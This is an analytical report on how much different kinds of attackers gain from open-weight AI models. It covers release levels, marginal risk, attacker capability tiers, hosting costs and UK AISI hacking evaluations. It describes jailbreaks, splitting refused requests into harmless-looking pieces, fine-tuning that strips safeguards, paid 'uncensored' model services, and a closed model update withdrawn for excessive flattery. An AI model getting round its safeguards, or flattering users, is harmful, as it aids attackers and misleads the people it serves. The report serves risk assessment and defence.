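# Which attackers gain most from open-weight AI models

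## Open weights, closed access and what counts as an attacker's gain

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and change. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and others have published such models, and researchers and businesses around the world build on them, as do fraudsters, hackers and propagandists. Governments and developers have argued for several years over whether the most capable models should be released this way, and they often treat "malicious actors" as one group. But attackers can gain different amounts from the same release, because some may already have something just as good and others may lack the hardware to run the new model.

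### Weights and the degrees of access

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the weights by running the model through a great many examples. The weights determine how the model behaves, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in its 2024 report on open models. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights only requires downloading them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking its developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small dataset to change its behaviour or skills.

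"Open-weight" and "open source" mean different things, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. These distinctions matter a good deal to researchers and competitors, but much less to an attacker, who can ignore a licence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, uses a seven-level scale of model release, from secrecy to full publication. At the closed end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the next levels, they can use it through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API while the weights stay on the developer's machines. All use through the developer's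 own app or API counts as closed access. The decisive step is making the weights downloadable, as with Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. Developers can go further by also releasing code and data, with or without conditions on their use.

Someone who can download a model may still be unable to use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) separate release, which makes a model available, from access, which also takes hardware, money and know-how. A user can run a model on their own machines, rent machines from a cloud provider, or pay a company that already has the model running. Self-hosting covers the first two arrangements. The third makes the use of open models more visible than is usually assumed, because the hosting company knows which model its customers are using and can monitor them if it chooses to.

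### What a developer gives up on release

Under closed access every request passes through the developer's systems, which lets the developer intervene in several ways. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, add filters, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and ban accounts. It can also patch a faulty model or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this last power with two OpenAI products. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

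Users can get around these controls with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Many harmful projects can also be split into requests that look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a typical case. A Russian-speaking malware developer asked ChatGPT for malicious code, and it refused. The developer then asked for building blocks, such as code to convert a program into another format, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI eventually banned the accounts. Closed access had slowed the developer down and left a record, but it had not kept the developer out.

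Little of this remains after an open release. Users can easily switch off external filters. The model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote this framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. One skilled team can also strip the safeguards and publish the resulting "uncensored" model for people who could never have made it themselves. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

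Some protections still work after a model's weights are released. If a developer filters hazardous material out of the training data, the model never learns it, and an attacker cannot restore that knowledge with a few rounds of fine-tuning. The attacker can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. Hosting sites can delete dangerous versions, which deters casual users, but determined users find copies elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point to shut down. The developer's best remaining option is to control when it releases the weights. Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations.

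### Marginal risk

None of this shows that a given release makes the world more dangerous, because a model may explain something that a library book explains just as well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) brought this point into the debate as marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing technologies and closed models already make possible. In its example of biological weapons, open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but so could the internet, so a study that tests only the model cannot show how much the model contributes.

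Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the risks of open models. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences against it. The analyst next asks how much risk open models add, judges how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The group checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that those six could not by themselves show an increase in risk, though the gaps did not make the studies wrong.

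Using this method, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had long had other tools for the job and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because a fine-tuned open image model that ran on a laptop let non-experts do what had previously taken skill with photo-editing software. The first judgement is now dated, because it relied on the state of the models in early 2024, when the group knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open one, and on an assumption that defenders would keep the better tools. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

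Estimates of an attacker's gain from open weights depend heavily on the baseline. The NTIA adopted a strict one. It counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from the same class of model kept closed, greater than the risk from other technologies or less capable models, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. The agency also cautioned that the existence of unsafe models does not justify publishing another that is equally unsafe.

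The *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights a weakness in the third condition. If developers measure each release against the one before, every step can look acceptable while the total risk rises substantially. Comparing a model with its predecessor helps a developer with the current release decision, while comparing it with the world of some years ago shows the cumulative effect of a series of such decisions. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions and both be correct.

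### Why the comparison has to be made for each attacker

Marginal risk is usually stated for society as a whole, but it comes from particular people who can do something they could not do before. An attacker's gain is what they can achieve with a release minus what they could achieve with their best alternative, which is the part that varies most between attackers.

How much an attacker gains from a strong new open-weight model depends on what they could already use, so an average would not describe any of the following four attackers. A fraud ring that already writes its messages with a commercial chatbot, using accounts in false names, gains by avoiding refused prompts and banned accounts, and possibly gains nothing if the commercial model writes better. A hacker who has been running last year's open model gains only the improvement from that model to the new one. For a group that could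 afford to hire a specialist, the gain depends on the specialist's price, speed and discretion. For a person with no AI, money or contacts, a strong model is a very large improvement, but they may be unable to run it or act on its answers.

How much an attacker gains from open-weight models depends on what else they could use, which can be hard to establish. OpenAI blocks its services in North Korea, but it has also banned a group of Korean-language accounts whose activity resembled known North Korean operations, although it could not confirm who was behind them. If North Korean hackers can get around the block, they gain less from open-weight models than they would if it kept them out.

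An open-weight model can also be more useful to some attackers than a closed model of equal ability. Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that set open models apart: more people can get them, users can customise them more freely, they run on the user's own hardware, the developer cannot take them back, and monitoring is weak. An intelligence service might accept a somewhat weaker model to keep its questions private. A spammer who can open another account in five minutes has less reason to accept one. The best open-weight models have tended to trail the closed ones by some months, but that gap is only part of what determines an attacker's gain.

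Zhang criticizes developers for often leaving such assumptions about the attacker unstated or stating them inconsistently. Two evaluations of the same model can then reach opposite conclusions because one team assumed a lone amateur and the other a funded laboratory.

### Why the known cases lean towards closed models

Counting cases of misuse by the model used gives a lopsided picture of who gains. A company that runs a closed model can inspect its own logs, and several companies publish what they find. OpenAI reported more than 40 networks of abusive accounts between February 2024 and October 2025 and has continued to publish reports, most recently *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), which covers a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. Nobody holds comparable logs for models that people run on their own machines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,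 observes that oversight of open models relies on their users being transparent, which malicious users will not be.

Attackers' use of locally run models can go undetected. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused, but the same user later had ChatGPT edit periodic status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described a much larger effort involving at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI learned of the local models only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit these reports. Otherwise, the public record would contain only the refused request.

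More often, investigators can't trace what attackers did next. In 2025 OpenAI banned Chinese-language accounts whose operators were writing phishing messages and looking into automating the work with DeepSeek's models. The company could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model.

The figures are hard to compare among closed models as well. The number of accounts a company bans depends partly on how much it spends on detection, so a company that looks harder appears to have more abuse, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI systems. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends on volunteers and press coverage, probably misses many incidents, according to the same study.

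Investigators who start from the harmful product instead of a company's logs may find more use of open models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Images differ from phishing emails and malware in many ways, so we can infer little from this about open models' share of other misuse. But it does show that the rarity of open models in company reports is weak evidence that they are rarely misused.

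Nobody knows how large a correction to make. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy article on open-weight models, cautions against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. That is fair, but the absence is not evidence of hidden misuse either, because the records would have the same gap whether unseen activity was extensive or almost nonexistent. Evidence about self-hosted use has to come from other sources, such as leaked documents, published military research, recovered malware and conversations between criminals. Each of these sources reveals more about some kinds of attacker than others.

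The attackers considered here include cybercriminals, lone individuals and terrorist groups, states that sanctions have cut off from the most advanced computing power, the Chinese military, and the operators of covert influence campaigns. An open-weight release is available to all of them, and the developer cannot exclude some while allowing others. These labels describe what attackers want or whom they work for, but give little indication of what they can do. For example, "cybercriminal" covers both a teenager with a rented tool and an organisation with a payroll.

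## How attackers are sorted by capability

Security analysts usually describe hackers by how they got into a network, which tools they used and what they took. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques from real incidents, follows this approach. As Zhang points out, it suits an investigation after an attack, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights has to think about people who have not yet used the model. The alternative is to sort attackers by their resources, such as skill, staff, money and time. Attackers with similar resources form a capability tier.

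### Five tiers of weight thieves

The US research organisation RAND (2024) defined five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, in a report on how AI companies could stop thieves from copying their unpublished models. The tiers gave companies and governments a shared way to discuss which thieves a given set of defences would stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to the theft of research know-how and kept the same definitions. The table shows the approximate upper end of each tier, with the budget for a single operation.

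| Tier | Staff and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider with less skill | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
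| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access from decades of work |

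The tiers rank operations, so one organisation can appear at several levels. An untargeted attack by a capable hacking group counts as OC2. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

The steps between tiers are uneven. The budget rises a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so a crew of three with $50,000 falls in the same tier as a group with $1 million. RAND acknowledged that attackers vary separately in funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure, and that it had simplified these into one scale on which each tier has every ability of the tiers below. It expected readers to adapt the tiers to the attackers they had in mind.

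OC3 is the most mixed tier, with well-known criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees. An employee may have little money and no hacking skill, but can already open files that a crime syndicate would need months to reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group these attackers because a company has to invest about the same amount to protect itself against any of them, although some of the measures differ.

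### Why the scale fits published models poorly

That reason no longer applies once a developer publishes the weights. A disgruntled employee's access gives no advantage when anyone can download the same file, while a crime syndicate still has its staff, money and experience. RAND left published models out of its analysis because guarding particular copies of them serves no purpose.

The scale also mainly measures skill at intrusion and espionage. A virologist who has never hacked anything would not meet even the OC1 benchmark, but might make better use of a model's advice on pathogens than an OC3 ransomware crew. A propagandist who understands a country's politics could be equally hard to place. The scale works better for cyberattacks, because stealing a model and breaking into a hospital's network take many of the same skills.

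Google DeepMind's safety policy, which Zhang quotes, uses the OC tiers. The company expects actors with low to medium resources to gain the most help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also considers those actors unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing its weights at the level of an OC3 group. If the company is right, ranking attackers by their ability to steal a model does not show who would gain most from it.

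### Six attributes instead of one scale

Zhang keeps the characteristics separate. Each attacker receives a tier on six attributes, which allows 12,500 different combinations.

Technical sophistication covers only skill with AI models. A Basic attacker writes prompts in someone else's app, an Intermediate one can run a model independently, and an Advanced one builds automated systems around models. Experts alter model weights, and Pioneers do things the field had not thought possible. The step from Basic to Intermediate matters most for open weights because Basic attackers cannot host a model themselves.

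Domain knowledge is what the attacker already knows about the relevant field, such as biology or hacking. Organisational capacity depends on the number of people and how they divide the work. Infrastructure is the equipment and facilities the attacker can already use. General resources are open to the public, Privileged ones require special access (a university laboratory, for example), Dedicated ones belong to the attacker, and Extensive ones operate on a large scale. Financial capacity is what the attacker could still buy. Time horizon is the time from the first preparations to the end of the operation.

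Two hypothetical attackers show how the attributes combine. The first is a cell of four extremists planning a biological attack. One has a biology degree, and the group has saved $20,000 and spent four months planning using consumer chatbots. The second is a ransomware group with forty staff, a management hierarchy, its own servers and malware, and several million dollars. It spends up to a month on each victim.

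| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | Extremist cell | Ransomware group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic, Intermediate, Advanced, Expert, Pioneer | Basic | Advanced |
| Domain knowledge | Uninformed, Aware, Educated, Skilled, Authoritative | Educated (biology) | Skilled (hacking) |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed (1–4 people), Group (4–12), Specialised (12–30), Structured (30–100), Institutional (100 or more) | Siloed | Structured |
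| Infrastructure | General, Privileged, Dedicated, Extensive | General | Dedicated |
| Financial capacity | Minimal (under $1,000), Low ($1,000–$50,000), Moderate ($50,000–$1 million), High ($1 million–$10 million), Substantial (over $10 million) | Low | High |
| Time horizon | Impulsive (under a day), Expedient (1 day–1 week), Deliberate (1 week–1 month), Sustained (1–6 months), Enduring (over 6 months) | Sustained | Deliberate |

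The ransomware group ranks higher than the cell on everything except time. The cell doesn't fit neatly on RAND's scale, because its members lack even the limited security expertise of OC1 but have more people, money and time than OC2. The ransomware group's knowledge tier depends on what it is trying to do. If it turned from hacking to biology, it would probably drop from Skilled to Uninformed, so a developer needs a separate profile for each kind of harm.

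Profiles like these help a developer decide what to test. Zhang describes a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone and has access to a university laboratory. This person already knows the textbook material, so a quiz on biological facts would reveal little about what a model adds. A better test would give trained biologists a model and measure whether it helps them plan and get past practical obstacles. Zhang's other example is a five-person criminal crew that is comfortable with AI but knows little about its targets. A test for this crew should measure whether the model provides the knowledge it lacks over several sessions.

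The same examples show how easily assessors can misapply the tiers. Zhang rates the microbiologist's technical sophistication as Intermediate, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer apps, which would be Basic. Whether the microbiologist could self-host a model at all depends on which tier is right. Zhang also rates the criminal crew as Advanced but describes its fluency as "intermediate".

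The bands for money and time are based on real attacks, but the evidence is uneven. Nearly all of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 prices. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, spent about $69 million on its nerve gas programme, which puts the cult in the same top band as the richest states. Zhang calls this band preliminary because so few cases exist.

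The evidence on time is harder to compare. For terrorists, Zhang relies on 272 American cases with usable information about planning, about one in five of which took ten days or less to plan. The figures for hackers leave out preparation and cover only how long intruders stayed inside a network before anyone noticed, a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both sets of figures as rough guides.

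### AI skill and biological skill

Tse and colleagues sort attackers mainly by what they can do with an open model. Their framework describes four types:

- Ordinary users do not change the weights. They rely on existing software for running models and on jailbreaks that other people have published.
- Skilled developers have a single server. They use public tools to edit models or to fine-tune them with LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model.
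- Professional teams can fine-tune an entire model and build agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps.
- Well-resourced actors have technical expertise, their own data, and money and computing power comparable to a developer's.

These types resemble Zhang's tiers of technical sophistication, but some skills are in the opposite order. Zhang ranks altering a model's weights as more advanced than building automated systems around it. Tse and colleagues say one skilled person can do light fine-tuning, while building agents takes a team. Neither skill requires the other, so any single ranking will misplace some attackers. For open models, Tse and colleagues' order seems more realistic, because public tools now handle much of light fine-tuning.

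The four types do not cover what else an attacker knows, so a skilled developer might be a virologist or know no biology. Rose, Moulange, Smith and Nelson separated AI skill from biological skill in *The Near-Term Impact of AI on Biological Misuse*, a 2024 report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to Zhang, they distinguished individuals from groups and graded each on AI research, training large general-purpose models, customising existing models, and biological research. An attacker who can download a capable open-weight model no longer has to train one, so a lack of skill in customisation or biology becomes the more likely obstacle.

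### Which attackers developers describe

Many developers publish frontier safety policies, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the sections on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks from twelve developers' policies, as they stood on 21 April 2026.

The coding company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power. Amazon described a cyberattacker with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, and a CBRN attacker who is not an expert in the subject. G42, an Emirati company, described a person with only introductory biology experience. Anthropic described people with basic technical backgrounds and, for novel weapons, moderately resourced teams with expert backing.

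Other developers used broader labels. Google DeepMind was concerned about "well-resourced state actors" in its cyber policy. Meta divided CBRN attackers into low, moderate and high skill, and Microsoft used a similar range for both CBRN attacks and cyberattacks. OpenAI referred to novices, experts, terrorists and professional hackers. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either kind of harm, while Anthropic and xAI described none for cyberattacks.

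The same science or engineering graduate could get a different label from each company. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a "basic" technical background. Microsoft's example of a "medium-skilled" attacker is someone educated in the same subjects. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a "novice".

Vague descriptions of attackers also make it hard to judge whether a test was realistic. Microsoft, for example, wants its tests to reflect the resources available to real attackers, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing which attackers it means. Testers have to decide whether a model passes if it solves a task once in a hundred attempts, or only if it succeeds within five. A patient group with money could make the hundred attempts, while someone acting on impulse probably would not. Zhang also cites the UK AI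 Security Institute's finding that models complete more hacking tasks when testers give them a larger computing budget, so a test run on a small budget may underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do. Zhang proposes that developers write a full attacker profile before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial.

The survey's twelve companies include Meta and OpenAI, which have released open-weight models, but not DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI or Alibaba, all major Chinese developers of such models. Zhang says DeepSeek and MiniMax in particular have largely not described their potential attackers in public. If these companies misjudge who will misuse an open-weight model, they cannot tighten access to it later.

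That gap has since narrowed a little. Z.AI, a leading Chinese open-weight developer that was also not among the twelve, publicly describes four types of attacker in its framework with Concordia AI. The twelve companies may also have changed their wording, since they revise these policies fairly often. Anthropic and Meta both issued new versions in April 2026.

### Bought skills and shifting tiers

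A profile records what attackers can do themselves, but many can buy what they lack. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019) describes a "grand cyber arms bazaar" in which advanced hacking tools are widely available from companies, criminals and open sources. It divides attackers into established actors, who have the best tools; emerging actors, who include some states and criminal organisations; and opportunistic actors. An organisation that watches only the established actors may be surprised by a newcomer with purchased tools. Criminals and states also work together. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) covers cybercrime that directly supports state activity.

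A low tier therefore limits some attackers more than others. The ransomware group in the table could hire someone to fine-tune a model. The extremist cell has much less money, and asking a virologist for help could expose the plot. Zhang partly accounts for this by separating what attackers control from what they can afford, but the ratings do not show which skills are for sale or who could buy them.

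Uncensored models take this further, because anyone can download one for free, even though making one counts as Expert work in Zhang's scheme. Tse and colleagues consider this transfer of capability from stronger to weaker attackers more important than any single type of attacker. A developer that tests only what ordinary users can do to its model will therefore underestimate the capabilities those users may soon have.

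Practical laboratory skill is harder to pass on. Zhang's tiers of domain knowledge rest partly on research into tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing a task and struggle to put into words. Some of that research identifies tacit knowledge as a main constraint on weapons programmes. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on this constraint. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case is a reason to doubt that an attacker's initial knowledge firmly limits what they can eventually make, although making explosives is a limited guide to growing viruses.

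AI is also changing what people with little training can do. In an earlier RAND study, AI assistance made no statistically significant difference for people attempting hacking tasks, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI capabilities of April 2026 had made offensive hacking much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. A developer that assumes novices have only the tools of 2025 would therefore overstate how much its own release adds to what they can do.

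## What it takes to run and modify an open model

An attacker can run a small open-weight model on a home computer, but running a large one usually requires renting machines or using a company that hosts it. In each case, the attacker can use an uncensored copy that somebody else has made. These options differ in cost, the skill they require, how capable the model is, and who else can see what the attacker is doing.

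### How much memory a model needs

AI models run on accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. For a model to answer at a useful speed, its weights have to fit in the accelerators' fast memory. The space they take up is the number of weights, or parameters, multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. Many models use 16 bits per parameter, but users can compress them to 8 or 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality.

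A model with one trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes (GB). A common data-centre accelerator has 80 GB of memory, so it takes seven accelerators to hold the weights. The model also needs working memory for the text it reads and writes, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users. A standard server with eight of these accelerators has 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB for working memory.

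The leading open-weight model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, where the Chinese company publishes the weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1,400 GB, which requires eighteen 80 GB accelerators. In practice, that means three servers with 24 accelerators in total. The table shows the same calculation for models of other sizes, counting only the weights.

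| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | One, mostly empty |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One, mostly empty |
| GLM-5.1 | 754 billion | 377 GB | 5 |
| A one-trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Some large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time, which reduces the computation they need but not the memory. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) explains this in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, using the example of Kimi K3, the model that Moonshot trained further to make K3.1 Pro. K3 contains 896 specialised sub-networks and uses 16 of them at each step. The next step may need a different 16, so all 896 have to stay in memory.

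### Running a small model at home

An ordinary gaming computer can run a small model. In *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, Guézennec (2026) describes running uncensored models on a PC with 8 GB of video memory to teach people how AI safeguards work. At 4 bits per parameter, 8 GB could hold at most 16 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the model also needs working memory. A 27-billion-parameter model needs a single, more expensive graphics card.

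Demand for models of this size is high. Enterprise DNA's *An "uncensored" 27B open-weight model claiming near-frontier reasoning at 4-bit quantization* reported 552,026 downloads of one uncensored version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. One person or automated system can download the same file many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of users. The claim of near-frontier reasoning comes from the maker of the uncensored version.

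Running a model on a home computer takes little skill and, for someone who already owns the machine, costs little more than electricity. No provider can see the prompts or close the account. But models small enough to run this way are less capable. A 27-billion-parameter model is about a hundredth the size of K3.1 Pro, and some criminals complain about the local models they have tried. A small model may be good enough for drafting fraudulent emails, but the open models that do best in hacking tests are too large for any home computer.

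### Renting machines for a large model

An attacker can rent the 24 accelerators needed to run K3.1 Pro from a cloud company by the hour instead of buying them. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per accelerator, this would cost $1,728 a day. An amateur with the $1,000 budget of RAND's OC1 tier could afford about 14 hours, a professional with OC2's $10,000 almost six days, and a crime syndicate with OC3's $1 million more than a year and a half.

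Moonshot recommends far more hardware than this minimum. According to 快刀青衣, it officially recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, which would cost over 17 million yuan (more than $2 million) to buy and draw about 45 kilowatts at full load. Renting 64 at the same illustrative $3 an hour each would cost $4,608 a day. A single attacker can probably manage with fewer, because a recommended set-up normally has to serve many users quickly.

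Somewhat smaller models need only one server. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) estimates that this French model needs eight accelerators and more than 1,000 GB of memory, so each accelerator must have well over 80 GB. Yoneda's *Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node* (2026) describes how the engineering company Fixstars ran GLM-5.1, a model from Z.AI, on one eight-accelerator machine. With Nvidia's B200 chips, the machine met all of Fixstars' speed targets while 90 people used it. One server could therefore support a fair-sized criminal organisation, or a small business that sells criminals access to a model.

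Running a large model well also takes skill. On the older H200 chips, the slowest tenth of requests at first waited at least 59 seconds for a reply to begin, and Fixstars' engineers cut this to 3.8 seconds. A lone attacker might put up with a slow model, but a criminal service with paying customers would need someone who can tune it this way, or enough money to rent better chips.

### Paying for a hosted copy

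Someone without the hardware for a large model can pay a company to run it. These companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. According to 快刀青衣, K3 cost $15 per million output tokens when Moonshot released its weights in July 2026, about a third of the price of closed models of similar ability. The recommended hardware costs $2 million or more, which would buy over 130 billion output tokens at that rate. Few attackers will ever need that much text, so privacy and control are usually better reasons than saving money for them to self-host a model of this size.

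A customer of a hosting company gives up some of both, since the company can monitor and ban its users. But a customer who loses one account can use the same model through another company, and not every company wants to refuse. One service that hosts uncensored models sells for $20 a month (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). The service's page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers an uncensored version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and advertises that the service keeps no customer data by default. It markets the service to security testers, content moderation teams and defence contractors, who have legitimate uses for a model that never refuses.

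For $20 a month, a service like this lets customers without much computing power or expertise use a large model whose safeguards someone else has removed. This weakens the argument of Tse and colleagues, who expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors because running and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise. Their reasoning still holds for attackers who do the work themselves, but the attackers who still need their own hardware are mainly those who want to fine-tune a model for a particular purpose or cannot risk anyone else seeing their prompts.

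### How capable the leading open models are

The effort is worthwhile only if the model is useful. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities. AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well.

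One part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

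The other part tested whether the models could carry out a long attack without human help. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. AISI gave each model initial access to the network and ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best even when new.

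AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI considers the results from simulated networks weaker evidence than those from short tasks, because it has far fewer networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

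The open models were also cheaper to use, as the following table of AISI's costs shows. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model compared | Cost per task | Open model's cost per full network run | Closed model's cost per full network run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | $46 | $85 |
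| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | $1.19 | $85 |

At these prices, an OC1 attacker's $1,000 would pay for 21 full runs with GLM-5.2 or about 840 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro therefore suits someone who wants to try simple attacks on a very large number of targets, while GLM-5.2 suits someone who needs to get further into one network. AISI based the figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so an attacker's actual costs could differ.

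Safeguards hardly affected the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly when it involved reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works), but a few repeat attempts got past these refusals. So an attacker using these models for hacking may not need an uncensored copy.

AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But its simulated networks have no human defenders or defensive software, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real, well-defended company would be harder to attack. The results cover only hacking and don't show how far open models lag in biology or persuasion.

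### Newer models

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that the figures in its comparison could not predict whether open models would make similar gains. An early indication came that July, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. They published the results as the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

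K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best closed models. In the simulated network it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the entire attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

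The gap was wider in a test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. ExploitBench, a set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which attackers can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

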